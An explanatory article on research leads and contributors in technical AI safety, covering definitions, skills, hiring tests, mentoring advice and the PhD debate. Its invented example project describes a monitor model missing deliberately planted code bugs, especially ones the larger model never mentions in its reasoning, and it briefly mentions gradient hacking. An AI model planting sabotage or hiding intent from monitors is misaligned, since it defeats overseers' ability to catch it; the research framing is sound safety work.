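# Research leads and research contributors in technical AI safety

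## What separates a research lead from a research contributor

Technical AI safety research looks for technical ways, rather than laws or company policies, to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Universities including Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge also have research groups, and several nonprofits work in the field, such as METR, which tests whether advanced systems could do catastrophic harm. The field has been small for most of its history. *AI safety technical research*, a 2023 review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, with a plausible range of 76 to 536.

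Technical AI safety research ranges from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers write code, train or prompt existing AI models, and measure what the models do. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that may not exist yet by proving theorems, building mathematical frameworks, or making more philosophical arguments and checking them with mathematics. One well-known theoretical problem, "eliciting latent knowledge", is how to get an AI system to report honestly what it knows.

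People who give career advice in this field also distinguish research leads from research contributors. Colleagues count on a lead mainly to choose, propose and direct good projects, and on a contributor mainly to carry projects out quickly and well.

### Where the distinction comes from

An older division, still in use in 2022, split the jobs into research and engineering. Researchers directed the programme, and engineers built the systems and did the analysis it needed.

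The lead and contributor labels come from Rohin Shah, who now heads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind (AGI is artificial general intelligence; alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want). He gave career advice for alignment researchers in an *FAQ* (2021). The advice reached many newcomers through Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), which copies almost all of its section on roles from Shah, with acknowledgment. In that version, leads add value "primarily by choosing and leading good research projects", and contributors "primarily by executing projects quickly".

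Shah separates leads from contributors by what the organisation relies on them for, whereas the older split went by kind of work. Someone who wrote code all day was an engineer under the older split, but could be a lead under Shah's if they also decided which code was worth writing. Shah had a practical reason for the change, since lead posts tended to go to people with PhDs.

80,000 Hours based its 2023 review in large part on Rogers-Smith's guide, and Shah was one of its reviewers. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI, also credits Shah's terminology. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* defines a research lead as someone who generates and filters research ideas and "determines how to respond to results". That last part is a useful addition because it makes the lead responsible for decisions during a project as well as the choice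 at the start. But all of these definitions go back to Shah. Their agreement is decent evidence of how people in the field talk, but much weaker evidence that research teams actually divide up this way.

### The skills each role needs

Rogers-Smith gives rough skill levels for the roles. "Research taste" means the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, from choosing a problem to choosing the next experiment. "Epistemics" is the field's slang for how carefully a person reasons and weighs evidence.

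| Role | Research taste | Knowledge | Programming and machine learning engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical lead | Strong | Strong, in alignment and machine learning | Moderate |
| Empirical contributor | Moderate | Moderate, in alignment | Strong programming; most jobs also need strong machine learning engineering |
| Theoretical lead | Extremely strong, plus extremely strong epistemics | Strong, in alignment | Perhaps a little |

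These ratings are one researcher's rough judgements and are not based on data. The two empirical rows are close together because a lead also needs moderate engineering skill and a contributor also needs moderate taste.

In the comments on Shah and Irving's *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (2022), a reader asked whether a scientist working mainly on conceptual projects would need practical machine learning. Shah said yes, and that there would be a coding interview. Shah could imagine hiring an excellent conceptual thinker who did badly on the coding and only acceptably on the machine learning, but did not trust conceptual reasoning from someone with very little understanding of how AI systems work in practice.

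The guide also lists two other jobs. A professor is a lead who must also teach classes and mentor graduate students. A software engineer might build the framework that lets a team work with a neural network too large for one chip, or tidy a codebase so experiments run faster.

Theoretical leads face the highest bar for research taste, which Rogers-Smith attributes to the lack of feedback from reality. An experimenter with a poor idea usually finds out eventually, though Gleave and colleagues estimate that testing one idea empirically could easily take six months. A theorist can prove a correct theorem about a property that no future AI system will have, and nothing in the proof will show that the work was wasted, so theorists have to rely on their own judgement to spot poor ideas. Shah and Irving describe a milder case on DeepMind's Alignment team, which in 2022 used abstract arguments to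 check whether a technique could plausibly scale. This let the team iterate much faster but gave them less useful feedback.

Theory also has few posts for contributors. In May 2022 Rogers-Smith's guide named only one employer that offered them, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. A year later 80,000 Hours added some work at Anthropic and a group at Google DeepMind, and guessed that most theoretical contributors were in universities, for example as PhD students on somebody else's project. Neither source explains the shortage. A likely reason is that theoretical work consists mostly of thinking and writing, which leaves a theorist with little to hand over. Building, running and debugging an experiment is a large part of the work that a second person can take on whole, but a half-finished argument usually has no comparable part.

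### One project from question to paper

Suppose a company uses a small, trusted AI model to read the written reasoning of a larger one and raise an alarm when the larger model seems to be deliberately planting bugs in code. A lead on the safety team wonders whether the alarm works less well when the company shortens the larger model's reasoning to save money. Choosing this question is the lead's decision, and so is dropping two other ideas that would be easier to run but have no likely result that would change what the company does.

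The lead then needs collaborators. According to Shah's *AGI Safety and Alignment @ Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025), managers on his team generally don't assign topics. Team members choose their own, provided they can find enough collaborators and convince Shah that the project has a decent theory of change (a believable account of how the result would reduce risk). So in the invented project, the lead pitches the idea and the contributor decides whether to join.

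The lead and the contributor design the main experiment together. The lead decides to compare how often the alarm goes off on the same tasks with full reasoning and with reasoning cut to half the length. The contributor, who knows the limits of the computing setup, says that 400 coding tasks would take a week and 4,000 would take more than two months, so they choose 400. The contributor then decides how to build the experiment, including how to prompt the larger model to plant bugs, how to store the transcripts and what to test before starting the expensive runs.

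In the first results, the monitor catches 80% of the planted bugs with full reasoning but only 50% with short reasoning. Before showing anyone, the contributor reads thirty of the missed cases without being asked and finds that a length limit cut the text off halfway, before the incriminating passage. Fixing the limit raises the short-reasoning figure from 50% to 72%. Deciding whether to believe a result takes research taste, and here that decision fell to the contributor working on the code.

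An eight-point gap is harder to act on. The lead could publish it, abandon it or dig further. The contributor mentions a pattern that nobody else had noticed, which is that in most of the remaining misses the larger model never wrote about the bug at either length. Because of this, the lead decides that these misses are the better question, cancels a planned set of runs at other lengths, and turns the project towards bugs that the model never mentions in its reasoning.

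After that, the contributor repeats the runs with different random seeds and computes confidence intervals. The two write the paper together. The lead is responsible for the main claim and the contributor for the methods and figures, and they argue about how strongly to word the abstract.

### Blurred boundaries and job titles

Shah concedes that "it isn't feasible to fully separate these two activities", and the invented project suggests why. The contributor made at least two decisions that changed the result, and a lead who couldn't follow the debugging would have published the wrong number.

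The distinction is even less clear at large AI companies. In 2023, 80,000 Hours called it "increasingly blurry" at some of them. Rogers-Smith had already said the boundary between researchers and engineers was dissolving at Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because those companies gave less weight to the PhD as a signal and partly because their research depended more on large-scale engineering than on new directions.

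In 2022 DeepMind had separate job titles for Research Scientists and Research Engineers. Both could lead a project if they convinced their manager and collaborators that it was worth pursuing, but the company explicitly expected only the scientists to do so. Shah and Irving wrote that engineers "can and do propose and lead projects if capable", and pointed to a recent paper with an engineer as last author, which in machine learning is usually the senior person's position. OpenAI and Anthropic gave everybody the same title, Member of Technical Staff.

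By 2026 DeepMind had mostly adopted the single title, at least informally. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say they think of the job as "member of technical staff", though some people will have more of an engineer or a scientist "flavour". They want researchers who are also fairly skilled engineers. DeepMind still used the separate titles formally, and that same month it advertised a post as *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026).

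Anthropic's usage is mixed as well. In July 2025 its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, stated that the boundary between research and engineering had dissolved with the arrival of large models, and that all research and engineering hires shared the title Member of Technical Staff. It also described applicants as "strongly bimodal" in their research and engineering experience, which is why the company interviewed the two groups differently. By November 2026 the page, now headed *Shape how AI meets the world*, no longer mentioned the shared title, though it still stated that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. Anthropic may still use the title, and in the trade press, Dunham (2026), in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*, describes labs across the industry replacing specific job titles with it. An Anthropic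 advertisement from early 2026, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, combined both of the old titles in one post and asked for people who see themselves as both. The sample projects ranged from building tools that test jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to contributing ideas to papers.

The old titles are still in use, but they are a poor guide to who leads. The roles remain distinct even where everyone shares a title, because somebody still has to decide what the team works on. That influence can be very unevenly spread even where people pick their own projects. In the 2025 hiring post, Shah guessed, with a "completely made up number", that Shah's own views drove about half of the team's overall prioritisation. Anthropic tells engineers they will have as much input into its direction as anyone else. That may well be true, but the claim appears on a recruitment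 page, where one would expect to find it either way.

### Which role has more impact

80,000 Hours thinks that lead roles are "probably higher-impact in general", but that a person's impact in any of these roles probably depends mostly on personal fit. Rogers-Smith goes a little further, reporting that most people in the field agree that anyone who can become a lead with good, novel research agendas should do so. (An agenda is a connected set of questions and projects that a person or team pursues over months or years.) The bar is high, since the guide's examples are Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, two of the best-known researchers in the field.

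The case for leads is mostly that their decisions shape other people's work. If five people spend a year on a question, whoever chose it has affected five years of work. A weak lead can waste those five years, which is a good reason to take the qualification about fit more seriously than the general claim that the average lead does more. That claim is little help to someone who would be an excellent contributor but a mediocre lead.

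Gleave and colleagues wrote their post to encourage people to become research leads, but they acknowledge that new agendas may not be worth much. If existing approaches are more or less enough, the most valuable work may be implementing and scaling them, and contributors would then be more valuable than leads.

Shah's own team seems to have moved in that direction. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025, Shah said that the team had plenty of ideas and that the hard part was getting them into Gemini, Google's AI model, where a safety change can interfere with any of perhaps a hundred other requirements. Over the previous year or two, the team had needed more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Shah's team is part of a very large company, and a nonprofit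 with three staff and no product might need the reverse. Shah thought that implementers still need taste because they have to test whether a safety system works, which means building a good evaluation and then not tuning the system merely to pass it.

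## How execution, prioritisation and research taste are learned

Research taste takes much longer to learn than programming, and contributors need some of both. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has written detailed advice on learning each. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings.) Nanda had mentored about 50 people by mid-2025, according to an 80,000 Hours interview.

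Nanda's main idea is that people learn a research skill about as fast as they get feedback on it. A researcher whose code crashes finds out within seconds and can try again, but may not find out for months that a topic was a poor choice.

### Skills in order of feedback

Nanda sorts the skills roughly like this:

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Planning and writing experiment code; running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
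| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change direction; rejecting bad ideas without trying them |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Some skills that are quick to learn have a part that takes longer. Most bugs show up at once, but a small mistake in how the code splits text into tokens can go unnoticed for weeks because the numbers look plausible. Anyone can read a graph within minutes, but learning to notice when it doesn't support the claim is much harder.

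The top of the table looks a lot like a contributor's job and the bottom like a lead's, though Nanda doesn't divide researchers this way. If this reading is right, it would help explain why people can become useful contributors well before they are ready to lead.

### Three stages of learning

Nanda suggests learning the skills in this order, in three stages. The first covers the basics and lasts at most a month. Beginners learn linear algebra, code a small transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) from scratch, and try a few standard techniques. They should then move on even if they don't feel ready, because a common mistake is to spend months reading papers before writing any code.

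The next stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. Nanda splits research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the results, and beginners mostly practise exploring and testing in these short projects. A beginner who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it's fine to drop the problem. At the end of each project, the beginner spends at least an hour working out what went wrong and what to do differently.

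In the third stage, researchers work in sprints of one to two weeks. They review each sprint for an hour or two, then switch to something else unless the project looks really promising. Switching by default keeps them from spending months on the first ambitious idea they try. It also gives them more practice at deciding whether to stop, a skill that is slow to learn. Someone working in two-week sprints makes that decision about 25 times a year, compared with four times for someone who reconsiders only after each three-month project.

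Nanda tells beginners to borrow a problem from a mentor or a published paper, because finding good problems is the slowest skill to learn and they would otherwise get stuck on it before practising anything else. One paper found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether the model refuses a request, and a suggested starter project is to check whether this also holds for another model. The beginner can reuse the original data, and if their results are nothing like the published ones, they have good reason to check their own code first.

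In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda also advised people learning to code to write the code themselves and use an AI model only as a tutor. If they just want a working program they will never build on, they can leave the writing to a coding agent.

### Prioritisation

Researchers have to choose what to do next at every level, from a single experiment to a whole project. Nanda thinks these choices often separate a failed project from a great one. Choosing well takes taste, but people also make basic mistakes because nothing prompts them to stop and think.

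Nanda recommends a routine in which researchers write down one goal each for the whole project, the current few weeks and the next few days. At least once a day they check whether their work serves those goals, and once a week they do a longer review. Before starting any experiment that will take more than half an hour, they list some alternatives. Between these checks, they follow the plan without worrying about whether it is the best one.

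Nanda compares options by how much a researcher would learn from each per hour. A crude test that takes an afternoon and could rule out the whole idea should usually come before a conclusive one that takes three weeks. Researchers can also practise by writing down why they chose an experiment and checking later whether the reason was sound.

Some researchers stay with a failing idea for weeks, while others switch so often that they learn nothing from any of their ideas. Advice to give up sooner helps the first group but makes the second group's problem worse.

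### What research taste consists of

Some researchers use "research taste" narrowly, as Olah (2021) does in *Research Taste Exercises*, where it means roughly the ability to choose good problems. Nanda uses the term more broadly to also include decisions such as which odd result deserves a closer look, whether an experiment will settle a question, what else could explain the data, and which claims belong in the paper.

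Nanda breaks taste down into four ingredients:

- Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a waste of time.
- A conceptual framework is the explicit knowledge that lets a researcher back up that feeling or overrule it.
- The strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter and what other people have already tried.
- Conviction is enough belief in a direction to keep going through bad results.

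The invented monitoring project shows how these could work together. The lead may have had a hunch that the bugs the larger model never wrote about were more interesting than the eight-point gap. The conceptual framework explains why, since a monitor that reads only written reasoning will struggle to catch a plan that never appears there. In the strategic picture, the bugs matter because companies might rely on such monitors. Cancelling the planned runs also took some conviction.

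Nanda compares a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network, which starts with poor guesses and needs many varied examples to improve. But Olah reckons that researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. They can look for more examples or learn more from each one. To learn more from each, Nanda suggests making predictions and asking afterwards whether luck, execution or judgement explains the result.

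Novices often become confident in their research ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones, and they can't easily tell whether their confidence is justified. Nanda often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that seeing a few of those ideas fail helps a lot. Pursuing a flawed idea once or twice is therefore not a bad outcome for a beginner, especially if the project lasts only a few days.

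### Mentors and other sources of feedback

Researchers get much less feedback on their ideas than on their experiments. A hypothetical researcher who works 2,000 hours a year and runs two-hour experiments back to back would get 1,000 results. If each project took three months, they would learn only four times a year whether a project was a good choice. These numbers are crude, because real researchers run experiments in parallel and also need time to think and write, but no realistic correction would close the 250-to-1 gap.

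A mentor can supply more examples. Nanda suggests that before each meeting, the mentee list some questions and predict the mentor's answers. The mentee then asks the questions, discusses any surprises, and paraphrases the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees with the summary. Ten predictions a week would add 500 comparisons to the four project results in the example.

L Rudolf L made a similar estimate in *A model of research skill*, a January 2024 essay listed on the *Research Taste* page of LessWrong, a forum where people in AI safety often post. A big machine learning experiment might take a month, but a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, which is about 7,000 times faster per idea. This compares only speed, and a mentor's comments are less reliable than an experiment.

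Nanda and Olah suggest several other exercises, and Nanda credits Olah as an inspiration:

- Rate your own ideas from 1 to 10, ask a mentor to rate them too, and discuss the biggest differences. Nanda advises doing your own ratings before seeing the mentor's.
- Read the introduction of a paper, stop, and predict the methods and results. This gives quick feedback, but failed ideas rarely become papers, so the examples are biased.
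- When someone else tries an idea that you also had, compare the result with what you expected.
- Ask other researchers how they choose their problems.
- Read about the history of science, and consider why some researchers pursued important directions that others ignored.
- Ask where your own research community's taste has been wrong over the last few years.

Good mentors suggest a first project, help choose experiments and push the mentee to abandon a direction that isn't working. They know which earlier papers matter and which simple methods a new technique has to beat. They also look for holes in the results and point out skills that the mentee hadn't realised were skills. As a new supervisor, Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting could make.

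Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers. Even a good mentor knows less about the details of a project than the person doing it, so mentees should sometimes overrule their mentor's advice. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that fairly junior researchers can often mentor newcomers well, and are more likely than senior ones to have time.

### How much taste a beginner needs

Experienced supervisors differ on how much taste matters early on. Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, gave rough weights to the qualities of strong collaborators:

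| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Implementing ideas quickly | 45% |
| Getting things to work | 25% |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% |
| High-level direction | 10% |
| Clear communication | 5% |
| Other, such as being a good teammate | 5% |

Ideally, Perez, who works at Anthropic, discusses an idea with a collaborator one day and hears the next day whether it worked. Perez advises keeping most experiments under about 16 hours, so that a researcher can run one overnight and prepare the next during the day. Perez also recommends starting new ideas with a few dozen messages to a chatbot and leaving slow methods, such as reinforcement learning, until last.

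This fits well with Nanda's emphasis on quick feedback. Perez also recommends learning to predict what a mentor would say. They differ more on reading. Perez thinks papers generally teach less than running your own experiments, except in cases such as the start of a new project, whereas Nanda also uses papers to practise research taste.

Perez gives direction 20% of the weight, but taste accounts for more than that. His category "getting things to work" includes choosing good next steps between meetings and predicting which ideas will succeed, and Nanda would count both as taste. Adding the whole category would raise the total to 45%, which is probably too high because the category also covers debugging. Perez gives direction even less weight for first-time researchers, since he usually sets the direction for them. So for beginners, the weights mostly reflect what a lead wants from a contributor.

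Perez thinks most people can become good or great by these criteria with 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice, and that talent is not the main limit for many of them. That may be optimistic for the hardest criteria, some of which Perez had only recently begun to meet after five years of research. Nanda says only that taste takes a while to learn.

L Rudolf L puts much more weight on taste, arguing that it explains most of the gap between junior and senior researchers and is the most important skill to develop. The essay uses a four-step proof to show how small differences in judgement compound over a series of choices. Someone with an 80% chance of choosing the right move at each step completes the proof 41% of the time (0.8⁴), while someone with a 60% chance completes it only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

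Nanda, by contrast, tells beginners to mostly ignore taste at first. The two views are compatible if taste matters most over a whole career but is easier to learn once someone can run experiments quickly. A beginner who takes a week to test each idea will get very little practice at judging ideas.

L Rudolf L's interviewees and Nanda disagree more clearly about scepticism towards one's own results. The interviewees generally thought a careful person could learn this quickly, and that many people needed only one round of peer review. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. If that is even roughly right, most people can't be learning enough from one round of peer review.

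The agreement between these accounts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. Nanda was one of three people L Rudolf L formally interviewed, and both writers recommend Olah's exercises.

### Testing the advice

The advice comes from practitioners' experience, and none of these writers compared beginners who followed a plan with similar beginners who didn't. Many of Nanda's mentees came through MATS, a selective training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, so some of them would probably have done well anyway.

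The advice may also not carry over to other kinds of research. Nanda says taste from other fields often transfers poorly and can bring unhelpful habits. The three stages were designed for interpretability, where one person with modest computing power can run many experiments in a day. Theoretical researchers have few equivalents of the quick skills in the table. They probably depend even more on mentors, although their mentors have also had less feedback on their own judgement.

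Experts may not be very good at judging ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers to predict which of two published ideas had performed better on standard tests. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right for only 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Using only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, but the team identified those experts using the same pairs, which inflates the figure.

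The experts hardly agreed with each other either. Individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins. The test was small and deliberately hard, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each answer. They also judged only which method scores better, not which question is worth asking. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about copying a mentor's ratings.

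Information theory gives a rough idea of how accurate a mentor has to be. Suppose each of the 500 yearly predictions is about whether an idea will work, yes and no are equally likely, and the mentor's mistakes are random. An answer that is right with probability *p* then carries 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information, so a perfectly reliable answer carries one bit. If the mentor is right 60% of the time, 500 answers carry about 15 bits, compared with 4 bits from four projects with perfectly clear outcomes. At 55% accuracy, the answers carry about as much information as the four projects, and at 50% they carry none.

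The calculation leaves out the mentor's explanations, which may be worth more than the verdicts. But it also assumes that the mentor's mistakes are random, and a mentor with a consistent blind spot will pass it on. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, who blamed most of his own research errors on listening to criticism from respected mentors. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice now.

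The same study gives some support to the comparison with training a network. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 initially did little better than chance at predicting which idea would win. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas with known results, it was right 77% of the time on new pairs. So past results contain patterns that help predict which ideas will work. A person doing four projects a year would need 1,500 years to see 6,000 results, though people presumably learn much more from each one.

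Two tests of AI models suggest that judging experiments and finding ideas are separate skills. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models fixed research problems with quick feedback and had a separate AI write all the code, so that scores depended only on how well the models chose and interpreted experiments. The best model reached the same score as the best human expert on each task in less than half the computing time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose new research from the literature available in 2025. The proposals reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that researchers published in 2026.

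This fits Nanda's view that people learn to have good ideas last, although models may not learn in the same order. Matching is also an imperfect measure of quality, because an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly. But that doesn't seem to explain the low score, since experts in a blinded review gave the worst ratings to the proposals whose ideas matched no human paper.

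## What employers ask for and how contributors become leads

Employers have published fairly concrete tests for contributors. They are much vaguer about what makes someone ready to lead, and mostly rely on a person's research record and whether they have a PhD.

### Tests for contributors

In 2022 DeepMind said it would probably interview any research engineer applicant who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper "in a few hundred hours". Reproducing a paper means rebuilding its experiments from the published description and getting roughly the same results. Three hundred hours is seven or eight weeks of full-time work.

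In 2023, 80,000 Hours reported that one hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview any software engineer who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. This takes less knowledge of research than reproducing a paper, but the applicant has to navigate a large codebase that other people wrote. Anthropic cared more about long coding experience than about machine learning, which it thought it could teach. DeepMind didn't expect its software engineers to know machine learning either.

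For theorists, the Alignment Research Center's *Early 2022 hiring round* listed four signs of a good fit:

- creativity, such as having ideas for getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows, even if the ideas don't work
- experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or turning vague concepts into precise ones
- broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science
- having thought a lot about the alignment problem, especially for very powerful systems

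The center was open to people with no research background. As a rougher check, 80,000 Hours suggested asking whether you could have got into a top-10 PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if you had spent your undergraduate years aiming for one.

DeepMind thought people often overestimated what it was looking for in applicants. An interviewer might ask whether an AI assistant would "gradient hack" (deliberately influence its own training) if it learned how that training worked. The question is too vague to have a correct answer, and applicants were free to ask what the term meant. The interviewers wanted to see how applicants think about confusing questions, because alignment researchers face them all the time.

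### What the tests still measure

These tests date from before coding agents could write much of a researcher's code. In 2022, reproducing a paper showed that someone could program, debug and keep going for weeks. A finished reproduction is now much weaker evidence that the applicant could have written the code themselves.

It can still be worth discussing in an interview. Suppose an applicant has an agent reproduce a paper over a weekend, and the new model scores 71% where the original scored 78%. If the applicant worked out whether the gap comes from a bug, a detail missing from the paper or a lucky run by the original researchers, they have shown a lot of what DeepMind wanted to know in 2022. If they never noticed the gap, the working code doesn't help their case. A fix to a major library has a similar limitation, because the maintainers' approval shows that the fix was good but not how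 well the applicant understood it.

The Alignment Research Center's list depends less on code, but theory may have the same problem. By 2026 the Center was taking expressions of interest from "automation engineers", which suggests it hopes to automate some of its own work. It also relied more on trying people out, which makes the qualities on a list much harder to fake. Most of its team first joined as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and it set significantly higher requirements for anyone who wanted a permanent post straight away.

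AI has also made written applications less useful. In December 2025 Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team at Google DeepMind would probably make fewer open calls for applicants because so many AI-assisted applications were arriving. The team once included a question designed to catch language models, but it also flagged perhaps 5% of the humans. Shah wasn't sure he could still design one without many more false alarms.

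Many employers still use timed coding puzzles. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a research lead at Timaeus, a small research organisation, advises practising until you can reliably solve medium-difficulty puzzles in under about 30 minutes. The author admits that the puzzles don't really test the skills people use at work. Employers accept this because hiring a bad candidate is much worse for them than rejecting a good one.

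### What hiring managers look for

Nanda describes hiring as an uncertain bet, because managers have little information and every applicant is trying to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore rely on evidence that is hard to fake, and the best evidence is a record of taking research projects from start to publication. If that record is strong enough, interviewers may only need to check for red flags and confirm that the applicant can write code and run experiments.

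In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called a paper "a portable credential". People may be more likely to read a paper from a famous university, but good work by an unknown independent researcher also counts once somebody has read it. Applicants can tell people at the company about their work, and Nanda suggests contacting junior researchers rather than team leads, who get too many emails.

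Nanda also looks for people who can turn an idea into a good experiment, understand the field's main concepts and criticise their own results. Productivity and conscientiousness matter a great deal but are very hard to judge in an interview. Nanda thinks references are mostly useless unless the manager knows the referee or the culture they come from, because referees exaggerate so much, especially in the United States.

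One of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down otherwise promising researchers is that they lack what he calls deep engineering skill, the ability to work in a codebase written by hundreds of people and too large for anyone to keep in their head. He distinguishes this from the ability to put together a quick experiment, which is often enough for academic or independent research but not for large companies. He doesn't know a reliable way to learn deep engineering except by working in large codebases, ideally alongside a more experienced programmer.

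In 2025 Nanda expected deep engineering to be much harder to automate than routine coding. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so that prediction may not hold for long. But employers still ask for engineers, as DeepMind's July 2026 hiring post shows. On Shah's team, the shift towards implementation has also meant more software engineering relative to machine learning research. An advertisement for a new applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind described the ideal candidate as having machine learning engineering experience, although the team was hiring both scientists and engineers.

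Engineers who know little about research can also find work in the field. Nanda described a small DeepMind team, run by Vikrant Varma, whose whole job is to speed up other people's experiments. Varma wanted to hear from engineers who could work quickly in complex systems, even if they knew nothing about machine learning.

### The bar for leads

A lead has to show that they can choose good projects as well as finish them. Nanda calls the ability to come up with great ideas and see them through "rare and very valuable". It is also hard to test in an interview, because it takes a long time to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

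Career advisers therefore use PhD admission as a rough guide. In 2022 *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* said that applicants need two papers for a decent chance of getting into a top-20 machine learning programme, one as first author at a workshop and one as about third author at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. Workshops are smaller events, usually attached to a conference, and accept papers more easily. 80,000 Hours repeated these figures a year later. Rogers-Smith warned that getting two papers before the final year of a degree takes some luck, and that many people might need a year or more as a research assistant first.

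Those two papers are better evidence that someone can carry out research than that they can choose good problems. A third author has usually helped with somebody else's project, and even a first author may have got the problem from a supervisor. Someone who meets the bar is ready to start training as a lead but is still far from being one.

80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of leads have PhDs, but a PhD isn't always a formal requirement. DeepMind said it would accept research scientists without one if they had comparable research skill, though it did not "expect to see such candidates in practice". In April 2022, Shah could name ten people outside DeepMind who didn't have PhDs but were doing lead-level work and were clearly worth funding.

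These ten people show that a PhD isn't essential, but not how well other routes work, because Shah didn't say how many leads there were in total or how many people had tried to become leads without a PhD and failed. He also thought that several of the ten might do much better work in five years if they got a PhD.

### The dispute over PhDs

The main argument for a PhD is that it gives people practice at running their own research agenda. Gleave and colleagues point out that PhD students have funding for three to five years, an incentive to develop their own ideas, and a supervisor whose reputation partly depends on their success. Three to five years is long enough to try at least two ambitious agendas. A contributor at a company may spend the same years on someone else's agenda. Independent researchers can choose their topics but often have no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at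 least an hour of mentoring every other week.

Nanda has no PhD and thinks getting one would have made his career far less successful. A PhD takes four to six years that a researcher could spend gaining experience in industry, and the pay is generally terrible. The pressure to publish can discourage students from admitting the limits of their work. Supervisors vary widely in quality, and the famous ones are often the worst because they have little time for their students.

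The two sides are closer than this suggests. Nanda told Wiblin that the field still needs people who can set new agendas, and that PhDs are often a better place to learn this because supervisors tend to allow more freedom than managers do. Gleave thinks aspiring contributors should work as engineers on a great team, where they will learn execution faster than in a PhD. Both also think the mentor matters a lot, and they advise applicants to ask a supervisor's current students what the supervisor is like. Nanda expects the differences between individual supervisors and managers to matter more than the difference between academia and industry.

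In the 2022 discussion *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, one commenter argued that a PhD improves research taste only if the supervisor has good taste and time to share it. Shah disagreed, saying that students also learn from each other and from trying many ideas. For someone starting at Berkeley straight after a first degree or a master's, Shah estimated about a 95% chance that a PhD would improve their taste at all. Any improvement is a low bar for five years' work, and Shah added that Berkeley might be an unusually good place.

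A commenter on Gleave's post objected more harshly that many PhDs teach bad habits, including writing to sound clever and sometimes even fraud. A defender of PhDs replied that even students with flawed supervisors learn basics such as comparing a method with a simple alternative, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. In the defender's experience, safety researchers with neither a PhD nor a close mentor often skip these steps. The defender said most students with flawed supervisors had turned out fine, but acknowledged that PhD programmes may have selected people who would have done well anyway. Such selection could also explain why most leads have PhDs.

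### How AI timelines change the calculation

A PhD looks like a worse choice if AI will soon do the research itself. Gleave estimates that becoming a lead takes about five years, so training for the role makes little sense if transformative AI is likely to arrive before then, and much more sense if it is ten years away.

Whether someone produces more by contributing now or by doing a PhD and then leading depends partly on how much more valuable a lead's work is. Suppose a year of a lead's work is worth *r* times a year of a contributor's, a year of PhD research is worth *w* times a contributor's year, and AI takes over the research after *T* years. Measured in years of a contributor's work, someone who starts contributing now produces *T*, and someone who does a five-year PhD and then leads produces 5*w* + *r*(*T* − 5). The two are equal when *T* = 5(*r* − *w*)/(*r* − 1).

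If a lead is worth twice as much as a contributor and the PhD research is worth nothing, the PhD breaks even after 10 years. If the PhD research is worth half as much as a contributor's work, it breaks even after 7.5 years, or 6.25 if a lead is worth three times as much as a contributor. These estimates are too favorable to the PhD because they assume every graduate becomes a lead and no contributor ever does.

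Nobody knows *T*, and informed people disagree about it. In December 2025 Shah thought AI might take a decade to match human AI researchers. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued that people should take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research within a few years. Qureshi's summary of the interview includes a plan for moving into AI risk work within months. In 2023, 80,000 Hours advised people not to let timelines affect the decision much. It thought personal fit mattered more, and that students could do useful work during a PhD and drop out if AI arrived sooner than expected.

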